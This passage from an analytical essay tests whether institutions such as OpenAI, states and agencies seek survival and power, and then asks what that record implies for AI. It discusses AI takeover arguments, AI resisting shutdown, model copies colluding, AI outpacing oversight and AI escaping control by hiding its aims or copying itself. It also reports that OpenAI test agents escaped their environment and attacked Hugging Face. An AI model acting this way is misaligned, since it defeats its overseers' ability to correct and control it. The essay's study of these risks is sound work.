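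According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the company when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake, then worth about $130 billion, will pay for more charitable work as the company grows. But the stake also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favor the growth it is supposed to restrain.

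OpenAI has a good argument that seeking money changed its methods rather than its mission. Its charter said that it would need substantial resources and had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. Its reason for dropping the caps on investors' returns is weaker. Altman wrote that the caps made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. In a competitive market, though, few investors would earn 100 times their money, so a cap at that level would cost them little. Altman's argument is stronger for later investors, because OpenAI had planned to give them lower caps.

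OpenAI's mission statement is poor evidence for or against mission drift. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of the word "safely" to the restructuring, but *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the removal to 2024, the year before the restructuring. The shorter version closely follows the mission sentence in the 2018 charter, which didn't contain "safely" either. In Perrow's terms, the official goal has hardly changed, but OpenAI has changed the rules for what happens when the mission and money conflict, which are closer to an operative goal.

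OpenAI's promise to stop competing was still in its charter in September 2026, and the restructuring agreements require the company to adopt the charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves the promise out, but Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Still, OpenAI has said little about how it would keep the promise. Its leaders would have to decide that a rival was both ahead of them and committed to safety, and they have strong reasons not to reach that conclusion.

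Evidence about how the new structure works is mixed. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) reports testimony that the nonprofit's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no pushback. It also found no public sign that the committee, which is made up of part-time directors, has its own staff. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI appointed a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but the *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the nonprofit's other nine directors also sit on the company's board.

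By mid-November California, whose attorney general had negotiated the restructuring, was suing both the nonprofit and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which the state still has to prove. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had already sued over the move away from nonprofit status. In May a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, so it never ruled on their merits (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had also filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, but in September it ruled out doing so in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026).

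OpenAI's own leaders proposed removing the main protection for its mission, and outsiders got them to keep part of that protection. This counts against the prediction that institutions will protect their missions, though it doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned its purpose.

Other AI developers face the same financial pressure. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI with Google, which is a conventional corporation, and Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation with a trust meant to protect its mission. She concludes that all three resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. "Any" is too strong, given the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested and Anthropic's recent pause in launches. But it's striking that companies with such different structures behave so similarly.

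### When survival defeats the mission

Even an institution that cares only about its mission can drift far from it. Suppose that each year somebody demands that it give up a tenth of what remains of its mission, and refusing carries a one-in-five risk of closure. Its leaders should give in, because 90 percent of the mission for certain is better than an 80 percent chance of keeping all of it. After ten years, they will have 35 percent of the mission left. If they had refused every time, the institution would have only an 11 percent chance of still being open.

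The answer changes if a concession also affects who makes the next decision. Suppose the concession brings in investors whose votes will later eliminate half of the institution's remaining mission. That leaves 45 percent of the original mission, so the leaders should refuse and take the 80 percent chance. Goal preservation therefore predicts that institutions will compromise on many things but fight hard to keep control of their own decisions.

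Instrumental convergence predicts that institutions will protect their survival, resources and goals, but these predictions can conflict because people who provide money often want control in return. The TVA gave its allies control of its farm programs, and OpenAI's board was ready to give up the nonprofit's control to attract investors. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting made the opposite choice, if its board was sincere about dissolving it to prevent the wrong people from controlling it. When the predictions conflict, an institution that protects its survival and resources may lose the goal they were meant to serve.

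As with self-dissolution, well-known cases can't show whether institutions more often keep their goals or drift from them. Mersland and Strøm's sample of lenders is the closest evidence here to a fair count, and it showed no general shift away from poor borrowers.

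## States: survival, power and restraint

When OpenAI's leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control, two attorneys general had the authority to object. France, by contrast, has no higher government that can close it or cut its budget, although other states can threaten it and its citizens can replace its leaders. States therefore show how institutions behave where outside control is weakest, and international relations scholars already have a theory of state behavior that closely resembles the convergence argument.

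### Offensive realism

Realists explain international politics mainly by states' competition for power. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the 1950s, thought states compete because their leaders are born with a desire to dominate, which makes power a final goal. In *Liberal talk, realist thinking* (2002), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues instead that states seek power because it helps them survive, whatever their leaders are like. He calls this theory offensive realism.

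*What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) sets out offensive realism's five premises. Each has a rough counterpart in the argument for instrumental convergence.

| Premise | What it means for states | Counterpart in the convergence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | No authority above states can protect them | The agent has to protect itself |
| Offensive capability | Great powers can harm one another | Somebody is able to shut the agent down |
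| Uncertain intentions | A state can never be sure that another won't attack | The agent can't rule out that somebody will try |
| Survival | States need their territory and independence to achieve any other goal | Most goals require the agent to continue |
| Rationality | States understand their situation and plan ahead | The agent works out what serves its goal and acts on it |

A state under attack has no police to call, and it can't know what its neighbors will want in ten years. Mearsheimer concludes that its safest position is to be the strongest state around. It will therefore take opportunities to gain power at its rivals' expense when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Its ultimate aim is hegemony, or dominating every other state in its system. Since oceans make it very hard to dominate the whole world, great powers try to dominate only their own region. The conclusion doesn't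 depend on what else a state wants, so a democracy that wants prosperity and a dictatorship that wants glory should behave alike.

Mearsheimer (2006), in *Conversations in International Relations*, says that states would have no reason to compete if they only wanted to survive and knew this about one another. His theory therefore depends on states being uncertain of each other's intentions. The chess robot, by contrast, would want more computing power even if it had no enemies. A state that stops seeking power because it is perfectly safe is consistent with Mearsheimer's theory, but it is some evidence against the broader claim that agents seek resources because resources are useful for nearly everything.

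Slenzok doubts the premise about survival. North Koreans might well be better off if South Korea absorbed their country, just as a firm's owners sometimes do better by selling it to a competitor. Slenzok quotes Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato's reply that firms exist to make money, but political entities "exist in order to exist", so they cannot merge. This reply makes survival a final goal, so the theory no longer derives it as a means to other goals. It also conflicts with events in 1990, when East Germany's parliament voted to join West Germany and the two Yemens united.

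### How much power is enough

Kenneth Waltz, whose theory Mearsheimer's builds on, thought that states should want only a moderate amount of power, a view known as defensive realism. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) describes power as "a possibly useful means". A very weak state invites attack, but a very strong one frightens other states into arming and uniting against it, which realists call balancing. Even purely defensive preparations can have this effect, because a neighbor can't tell whether new tanks are meant for defense or attack. Realists call this problem the security dilemma.

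More power can make a state less secure. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is its own strength divided by the total strength on both sides. A state with a strength of 30 has three rivals, with strengths of 25, 25 and 20. Its chance against one of the stronger rivals alone is 30/55, or about 55 percent. If it grows to 40 and all three rivals unite in response, its chance drops to 40/110, or about 36 percent. To get back to 55 percent against the alliance, it would need a strength of 84.

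Even if Mearsheimer is right that a hegemon would be safe, Waltz can still be right that a state shouldn't try to become one. Slenzok makes this criticism of Mearsheimer. Mearsheimer counts five attempts at regional hegemony since the 1790s: France under Napoleon, Germany in each world war, Japan in the 1930s and 1940s, and the United States in the Americas. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbors were unusually weak.

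Suppose hegemony would make a state completely safe, while a failed attempt to achieve it would leave the state with a 50 percent chance of survival. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the state's overall chance of survival is 60 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). It should try only if its chance of surviving without an attempt is lower than that, and few great powers have been in that much danger.

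If the attempts were unwise, they count against Goal Realization, at least for very large amounts of power. They still support Goal Pursuit, since four countries tried. But Mearsheimer lists nine great powers between 1792 and 2000, counting Prussia and Germany as one, so fewer than half made an attempt. He argues that the others lacked the opportunity. For example, Britain had the richest economy in Europe in the mid-nineteenth century, but would have had to conquer the continent from across the Channel. This explanation is fair because the obstacle could have been identified beforehand.

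His explanation of why the United States hasn't conquered Canada is harder to test. No sea separates the two countries, so he points to Canadian nationalism, which would make Canada hard to rule. He may be right, but almost every country has some nationalism, and unless someone measures it beforehand, it can explain any conquest that didn't happen.

The problem is more serious for Waltz's theory. Mearsheimer (2009) points out in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz doesn't assume states are rational. Waltz thinks that states often behave foolishly and that the international system punishes them for it, so those that follow successful practices tend to do better. His theory is therefore consistent with both a reckless bid for hegemony and caution. It describes what states would be wise to do and what tends to happen to them, but it can't test Goal Pursuit because it doesn't predict their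 choices.

Slenzok also explains reckless states by the fact that their rulers don't suffer the consequences of failure. Kaiser Wilhelm II lost the First World War and lived on a Dutch estate until 1941. Rulers' interests can also explain why a state submits to another. The president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, depends on Russian backing, so he gains from an arrangement that limits his country's independence. In cases like these, as with the mine inspectors who defended their salaries, the people in charge are using the institution for their own purposes. Private interest has the same weakness as nationalism as an explanation. It fits almost anything a state does, because somebody in power nearly always gains.

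### How states die

Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist who has studied states that fail to protect themselves, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

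Fazal's original article gave somewhat lower counts. According to Knowt's study notes on *State Death in the International System*, 50 of 202 states had died since 1816, 35 of them violently. The counts probably differ because Fazal later revised her list of states. On either count, states have survived at a higher rate than international organizations, 39 percent of which had ended, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni.

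Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) found a "tenuous" relationship between power and survival, although weak states should die more often than strong ones if power protects states. Location mattered much more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were more than twice as likely as other states to die violently, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first. Lemke's *How States Die* extends the study to territories that govern themselves without diplomatic recognition. According to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, defeat in conflict raised the risk of death, but Lemke's findings as a whole fit the idea of an international society with rules better than they fit realism.

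Poland shows why seeking more power may not help a state survive. In 1791 it adopted a constitution intended to strengthen its government and planned a much larger army. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia, which had promised to defend Poland, joined Russia in taking Polish territory in 1793, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided what remained.

These findings count against Goal Realization for power as a means of survival, but only over a limited range of power. Great powers rarely die, so most of the comparison is between small and middling states. A buffer state that doubles its army may still be far too weak to stop either neighbor, while a much larger increase might save it. The data also don't show whether the states that died had sought power, so they provide little evidence about Goal Pursuit.

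Many states clearly tried to survive. About half of those that died violently later came back, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of this. But states have responded to invasion in different ways. Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 and kept its independence. Denmark's government surrendered within hours when Germany invaded in 1940, because it thought fighting would get people killed and achieve nothing.

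After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. According to Knowt's notes, the yearly risk fell to about 6 percent of its earlier level, after controlling for the other factors Fazal studied. There was still no world government, and the strongest states were more powerful than ever, so offensive realists have to explain the decline by some other change.

Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and enforce. She also mentions nuclear weapons, the rivalry between two superpowers, and trade, which lets countries buy resources they might once have seized. If trade has made territory less useful, leaving a weak neighbor alone counts against Goal Realization for territory. If leaders could profit from conquest but think it wrong, their restraint counts against Goal Pursuit. And if they only fear sanctions, they are behaving as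 the convergence argument predicts. Fazal thinks states have followed the norm for all of these reasons, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

Powerful states also found other ways to control weak ones. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendly government and claimed no land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. Each invader gained a great deal of authority over its neighbor, but a count of annexations would not include either invasion.

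In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries declined but attempts to seize small pieces of territory did not. He doubts that the norm against conquest explains the change. His 2026 book covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. According to New Books Network's *Taking Territory*, he finds that the motives were often national image, domestic politics or military officers' ambitions. These attempts are poor evidence for instrumental convergence because the territory often did little for the states' security.

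Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an attempt to take a whole country, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may try the same if Russia keeps what it has taken. If they did, that would suggest that states' restraint since 1945 depended more on fear of punishment than on leaders' scruples.

### Giving up nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons should be about the most attractive resource for a state that fears attack. Scheinman (2021) recalls that some forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 countries to have them soon. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count only nine today.

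Many more countries have considered it. In 2017 Philipp Bleek counted the states that had reached each stage since the late 1930s.

| Stage | States that reached it | Of these, got no further or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Explored a weapons program | 31 | 14 |
| Launched a program | 17 | 7 |
| Obtained weapons | 10 | 1 |

Of the 31 states that at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons, 22 have none. Müller and Schmidt (2010) call this record *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*. If each state counts once, it goes against the prediction that most states will seek such a resource when they can.

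The number of states that explored or pursued nuclear weapons without obtaining them overstates how much those states gave up. Exploring may mean little more than commissioning a study, which is easy to abandon. Other states had little choice, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Governments have argued for decades about whether Iran intends to build nuclear weapons. Of the ten states that obtained nuclear weapons, nine have kept them.

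Realists usually reply that states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally that has them. Good evidence supports this in some cases. Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) opens with a 1977 meeting in Seoul, where a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that stronger American nuclear protection could keep his country from developing its own weapons. Scheinman also credits American pressure with ending secret programs in South Korea and Taiwan, both of which depended on the United States for their defense.

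If the protected states are listed beforehand, the reply predicts that they will stop their nuclear programs and that unprotected states will continue theirs. Britain and France had the same American guarantee as the rest of NATO, but both built nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland belonged to no alliance, and both gave up their plans. A realist can say that France didn't trust the guarantee and that Sweden privately expected American help, and some historical evidence supports each claim. But if a state counts as protected whenever it stops and as unprotected whenever it builds, no case could disprove the reply.

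South Africa had no nuclear ally and was increasingly isolated because of apartheid, so alliance protection can't explain its case. Its government began work on nuclear explosives in the 1970s, when Cuba was sending troops to Angola and the government feared Soviet influence in southern Africa. It built six bombs and started on a seventh. In a crisis, it planned to hint that it had them, then tell Western governments privately, and finally test one openly, hoping to frighten the West into helping.

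F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and within months ordered an end to South Africa's nuclear weapons program. Workers took the bombs apart, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons. De Klerk told the public about the program in 1993. He said the threat had faded, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, and that the weapons had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries.

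South Africa's decision to destroy its nuclear weapons is consistent with defensive realism, because Waltz thought states should want only as much power as their security requires. The decision fits badly with Mearsheimer's offensive realism, which assumes that no state can know what others will intend in future. On that assumption, a few years of reduced threat are no reason to destroy a deterrent that took more than a decade to build. Defenders of Mearsheimer who say that South Africa no longer needed its bombs have given up that assumption.

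Many observers suspect that another motive was to keep a Black-led government from inheriting the bombs, since de Klerk's government was preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC). Destroying a resource before opponents can use it would be rational for rulers who care more about their own goals than about the state's power. The motive is hard to confirm, because the officials who would know have good reason to deny it. But it can't explain why the ANC didn't restart the program after winning power in 1994. South Africa did keep the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, despite American requests to give it up, so its renunciation was less complete than the dismantling suggests.

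Ukraine is a useful comparison because Mearsheimer made a forecast about it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory. In 1993 Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep the weapons as a deterrent, and that it was unlikely to hand them to Russia, the country it feared most. The next year Ukraine agreed to give them to Russia in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States.

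HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, notes that Ukraine had never had operational control of these weapons, although it could have used them to develop its own program. So it gave up less than a working arsenal, and creating one would have been very expensive and lost it much foreign support. It could still have tried, though, and Mearsheimer was wrong about what it would do. He may have been right that keeping the weapons would have made Ukraine safer, since Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. If so, the case supports Goal Realization but counts against Goal Pursuit, because the weapons would have helped Ukraine survive and its leaders gave them up anyway.

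Most other states have made a similar promise without ever having had the weapons. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that forswearing them is risky for any state because future threats are uncertain, yet the great majority have done it. But the promise is barely a voluntary limit for a country with no reactors or physicists, which couldn't have built a bomb anyway.

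### A country that voted to end itself

Since 1945, states have united or broken up voluntarily much more often than they have died violently, according to Fazal, who is quoted in *what's the difference?* (2022), a reposted Vox article. Czechoslovakia is the clearest example of a voluntary breakup. Germany had dismembered it once before, in 1939, and it returned after the Second World War.

In the June 1992 elections, Czech voters favored Václav Klaus, who wanted rapid market reforms and a strong federal government. Slovak voters favored Vladimír Mečiar, who wanted slower reforms and much more independence for Slovakia. Neither could govern the whole country without the other. They negotiated a separation over the summer, and in November the federal parliament voted to dissolve Czechoslovakia. The country split peacefully on the last day of the year, after the two sides had divided most federal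 property two to one, roughly matching their populations.

The breakup of Czechoslovakia was self-dissolution by the definition used for charities and agencies. The country had an army, tax revenue and secure recognition, and no foreign power was demanding that it break up. In a poll that September, only 37 percent of Slovaks and 36 percent of Czechs said they would have voted for separation, and the politicians never held a referendum.

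A realist could reply that little was lost, because two successor states carried on the government's work. Such continuity was a good reason not to count agency mergers as ordinary closures, but it is a less convincing defense of a theory in which survival includes keeping the state's territory intact. The successors were also smaller and weaker than the country they replaced, and in 1992 neither could be sure of ever joining NATO.

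The politicians' own interests are a better explanation. Separation left Klaus and Mečiar each leading an independent country, without a rival who could block his plans. But this applies the prediction to leaders instead of the state, and other leaders with similar interests have made the opposite choice. Serbia's leaders went to war for territory when Yugoslavia broke up.

One could also reply that nations want to survive and will break up a state that stands in their way. This hypothesis would be reasonable if applied consistently, although the poll suggests that it doesn't fit the Slovaks of 1992 very well. It becomes untestable if the thing that is supposed to survive can be the state in one case, the nation in another and the governing party in a third, because almost any breakup preserves at least one of them.

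### A country without an army

José Figueres won a short civil war in Costa Rica in the spring of 1948, and on December 1 his provisional government abolished the army but kept the police. The 1949 constitution made the ban permanent, although it allows the country to raise forces for its defense or under an agreement among American states.

Two realist replies are fairly convincing here because an observer could have made both in advance. The army was small and badly equipped, so it added little to the country's security. Costa Rica was also joining the Rio Treaty, a mutual defense pact among the countries of the Americas that came into force two days after the abolition. Costa Rica did receive protection when armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua that same month and the Organization of American States stepped in to settle the conflict. The organization intervened again when another force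 crossed the border in 1955, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

Figueres also had a private reason to abolish the army, since it might have overthrown him. Officers had seized power in Peru and Venezuela that autumn, and in April 1949 his own security minister attempted a coup. For his government, an army was a resource that could endanger its owner, much as AA's trustees feared a large endowment would. If the institution is taken to be the government, abolishing the army fits the prediction that institutions try to survive, but it goes against the prediction that they try to gain resources.

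Figueres's personal safety can't explain why governments of different parties have kept the ban for more than 75 years, even in the 1980s, when Nicaragua was in a civil war and the United States wanted Costa Rica's help against the Nicaraguan government. The treaty doesn't fully explain the ban either, because the other Central American republics had the same promise of protection and none of them gave up its army in 1948.

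## Whether evidence about institutions applies to AI

The conduct of Costa Rica or a mine inspectorate is evidence about AI only if AI systems resemble institutions in the ways that affect how they pursue survival and power. Writers on AI have argued about this resemblance for years, usually with corporations as the example. Some think corporations show that the argument for AI catastrophe must overlook something, while others think corporations already behave like the AI systems people fear.

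### An argument that proves too much

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) breaks the usual argument for AI catastrophe into three steps. First, people will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably be terrible for humans, partly because good goals are hard to specify and partly because most goals give an agent reason to control everything. Third, the systems will be able to take control, either quickly or by gradually accumulating money and influence.

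Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to write a corporate goal that fully matches human values. A company that maximizes revenue may do well for years before it becomes powerful enough to cause serious harm. Corporations can also do things that no individual can, and they gather resources. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will take control of the future. Grace thinks it does identify real problems with corporations, but few people consider those problems a threat to human existence.

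This shows that the three steps leave something out, not that AI is safe. Grace suggests the missing factor may be that humans inside corporations rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough. Anyone making the argument about AI then has to state that difference and show that it holds. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

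Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument about AI don't apply to corporations, but she considers them inessential. One of them, the worry that training could produce a goal that nobody intended and nobody can detect, may matter more than she allows. A corporation's directors can deceive people too, but a court can question them under oath and read their emails.

### Corporations as the danger

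Elon Musk had described an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the planet in strawberry fields. In December 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that machines with this lack of insight already exist, and that we call them corporations (Chiang, 2017). He thought technology billionaires had imagined superintelligent AI as "a devil in their own image". Charles Stross, also a science fiction writer, made a similar comparison that month in his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross sees corporations as "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build something to pursue growth above all moral considerations.

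In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted much of the resemblance between companies and superintelligent AI. He wrote that Facebook's employees know people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values and ignore them. Alexander objected to treating the resemblance as evidence that fears about AI are absurd, because a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet the existence of stars doesn't show that nobody will ever build a fusion plant.

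Alexander is right about the logic, although Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism, and it's possible to worry about both capitalism and AI. Chiang's and Stross's picture of corporations is the weaker part of their case. Most of the new business owners Hurst and Pugsley studied didn't want their businesses to grow as large as possible, and managers with legal protection from takeovers seemed to prefer a quiet life. The picture fits some large companies much better, such as the tobacco companies that spent decades disputing evidence that cigarettes kill. Grace and Chiang both think corporations have goals that conflict with human welfare, and they differ mostly on how much harm this does.

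### What corporations can't do

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lists the differences in detail. He accepts that corporations far exceed individuals at work they can divide among many people. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But when a task is hard to divide, a corporation does little better than its best employee. A company the size of Microsoft could have hired excellent Go players in 2010, but it probably couldn't have beaten the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people around the world who voted on each move. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website, ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

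A small calculation shows why adding people helps so little. Suppose each employee proposes a plan, the plans average 50 points for quality with a standard deviation of 10, and the company always picks the best one. The best plan will average about 65 points with 10 employees, 75 with 100, and 82 with 1,000, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Even these gains are overstated, because the calculation assumes that employees think independently and that managers always recognize the best plan. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first thought one of its best moves was a mistake, so a committee of experts would probably have voted against it.

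Defenders of the argument for AI risk use this difference to answer Grace. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, employs roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide, and getting even those people to work together takes a great deal of management. But AI developers keep building more capable systems, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop before the systems become dangerous.

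This reply succeeds against the claim that corporations show powerful AI to be safe, but it also limits the value of institutions as evidence about AI. If corporations don't try to dominate the world because they would fail, their restraint is poor evidence about an agent that could succeed. Grace makes a related point about people. Controlling the universe might help her find romance, but it would take so much effort that the idea isn't worth considering. She thinks it would be easier for an advanced AI, and asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one. Nobody knows, and the record of institutions can't settle the question, because hardly any of them have had a realistic chance at that much power.

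Yudkowsky's list is less useful where it compares corporations with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. One difference it lists is that this AI is motivated to kill all humans. That is true of the imaginary AI by definition, but anyone making the argument must also show that real AI systems will have such motives.

### Governments as the comparison

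Another objection to Grace is that corporations are the wrong institutions to compare with AI. If the most powerful AI systems pose the greatest risk, we should compare them with the most powerful human organizations, which are governments. Governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons and have come close to using them by mistake. Some have seized great power over their own people and caused famines and mass killings. No government has ruled the whole world, but the record of governments is still less reassuring than that of a typical corporation.

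Governments are also one reason why corporations look fairly safe, since no government would let a company keep nuclear weapons. The British East India Company had less supervision. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India, and it stayed in power there until the British government took over its territories in 1858. So the good behavior of modern corporations may be better evidence of how well states control them than of what goal-directed organizations want.

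The record of governments also gives only mixed support to the case for AI risk. Fewer than half of Mearsheimer's great powers attempted regional hegemony, and most states that explored nuclear weapons have none today. Governments have been much more dangerous than corporations, but the prediction that they will take every useful form of power is wrong.

### Human members and their work

An institution can carry out a plan only if enough people agree to do the work. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers in the units assigned to attack refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Yudkowsky makes the same point about tobacco companies, whose employees were willing to sell a deadly product but would presumably have refused to carry out a plan that killed everyone, including themselves.

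The protection that comes from members refusing to do harm is much weaker when the victims are outsiders. It could also be missing from an AI system, which has no human members to refuse. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a model that has learned from human writing may pick up some human scruples. But an AI's refusal depends on how well that training worked, whereas an institution's staff already have consciences when they join.

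Human members are also a major reason institutions protect themselves. The mine inspectors fought closure because they had mortgages, and O'Connor had come to enjoy running the March of Dimes. An AI system has no mortgage, so if most institutional self-preservation comes from staff protecting their own jobs, the record of institutions will make AI look more likely to resist closure than it is. An AI therefore lacks both some of the restraints that human members provide and some of their reasons to fight closure.

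#### Internal conflict and copying

Yudkowsky notes that people inside a corporation don't always work toward the same goals. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because the company would get most of the profit and the executive would go to prison. A board can also contradict itself even when each member is consistent. A single AI system might avoid these problems, and a developer can run many copies of it at once. Yudkowsky expects copies of a paperclip maximizer to cooperate perfectly.

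Replacing people with copies of one AI model can make a harmful plan more likely to go ahead, even if each copy is as likely to refuse an order as a person would be. Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The plan has a 12 percent chance of going ahead (0.9^20). If 20 copies of one model replace the people, all the copies behave alike, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model refuses, the plan has a 90 percent chance of going ahead.

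If real AI systems behave this way, comparing them to institutions makes them look safer than they are, because disagreement among an institution's members stops many bad plans. But copies of one model don't always behave alike. They may receive different instructions or information, and the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Copies can also have conflicting goals. Two copies that are each working to help their own user win a lawsuit will be opponents if the users are suing each other.

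#### Dependence on human labor

Employees can also stop an institution by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Today's AI systems depend on people too, who build the chips, maintain the power stations and repair the data centers. For now, an AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to keep those people alive and cooperative.

This reason would weaken if machines could do the same work. So the record of institutions is a better guide to AI systems that still need human help than to systems that don't. Past governments might also become a poor guide to future ones, because a government with robot soldiers wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing to storm a parliament.

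#### Speed

A corporation can do more work at once by hiring more people, but it can't make any one person think faster. AISafety.info points out that no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. A corporation also has to wait for meetings and approvals, so it often reacts more slowly than an individual would. This slowness gives courts, regulators and journalists time to respond. For example, the attorneys general had months to negotiate over OpenAI's restructuring.

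An AI that works 50 times as fast as a human team could do almost a year of the team's work between two weekly oversight meetings. Some tasks, such as waiting for concrete to set, would still take as long as before. But an overseer who relies on noticing a problem and then discussing it may act too late.

Speed mainly affects how much damage an agent can do before somebody stops it. It doesn't give the agent a new reason to seek power, so it has little direct effect on Goal Pursuit. The institutional evidence about motives may therefore apply to AI despite the difference in speed, but the evidence that people usually manage to contain institutions is much less likely to apply.

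#### Law

The law often punishes a corporation's managers personally, which gives them a reason to obey even when breaking the law would benefit the company. Yudkowsky imagines a corporation that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The employees who arranged the killing would take most of the risk and receive only a small part of the benefit. A court can't imprison an AI system, and a fine would matter to it only if it needed the money.

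But the law also gives institutions ways to defend themselves. The United States Institute of Peace could sue because it was a corporation with legal rights, and other institutions own property, sign contracts and pay lobbyists. AI systems have no such rights. Their developers can also test them thousands of times, read records of what they did, and retrain or delete them. Employers have no comparable power over their managers. As long as developers keep these powers and use them well, AI systems should find it harder than institutions to resist their principals. An AI that could hide its aims or copy itself elsewhere would escape much of this control.

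### Do smarter systems become more coherent?

Finally, Grace suggests that corporations may be too incoherent to be very dangerous. Here, an agent is coherent if its behavior consistently serves one set of goals. Grace calls systems "pseudo-agents" if they push toward a goal without taking every effective opportunity to reach it. A pseudo-agent whose job is to make Walmart profitable would plan and forecast like a good executive, but it wouldn't consider manipulating everybody's brains. Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

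The usual reply is that people will also want AI to do things nobody knows how to do, such as preventing all disease. A system that reliably achieves such a goal has to find new methods, many of which may involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. That is a good reason to expect some AI systems to go beyond familiar behavior, but it doesn't show how consistently they will pursue a goal.

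Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, surveyed people's opinions to test his "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them compiled a list of 60 machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the second group to judge how well each entity's behavior could be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", an unchanging measure of how good each outcome is.

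Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his theory, and nobody ranked entities on both intelligence and coherence. Among machines, among living creatures and among organizations, the entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. Machine learning models also ranked well below living creatures of similar intelligence on coherence.

The survey is only suggestive, as Sohl-Dickstein says. The participants were few and had similar backgrounds, and they disagreed widely about coherence, though not about intelligence. They may also have found simple things easier to explain. A thermostat looks perfectly coherent because it does only one thing, but it will run the heating all day with the window open. A person or company with complicated goals may look inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know those goals.

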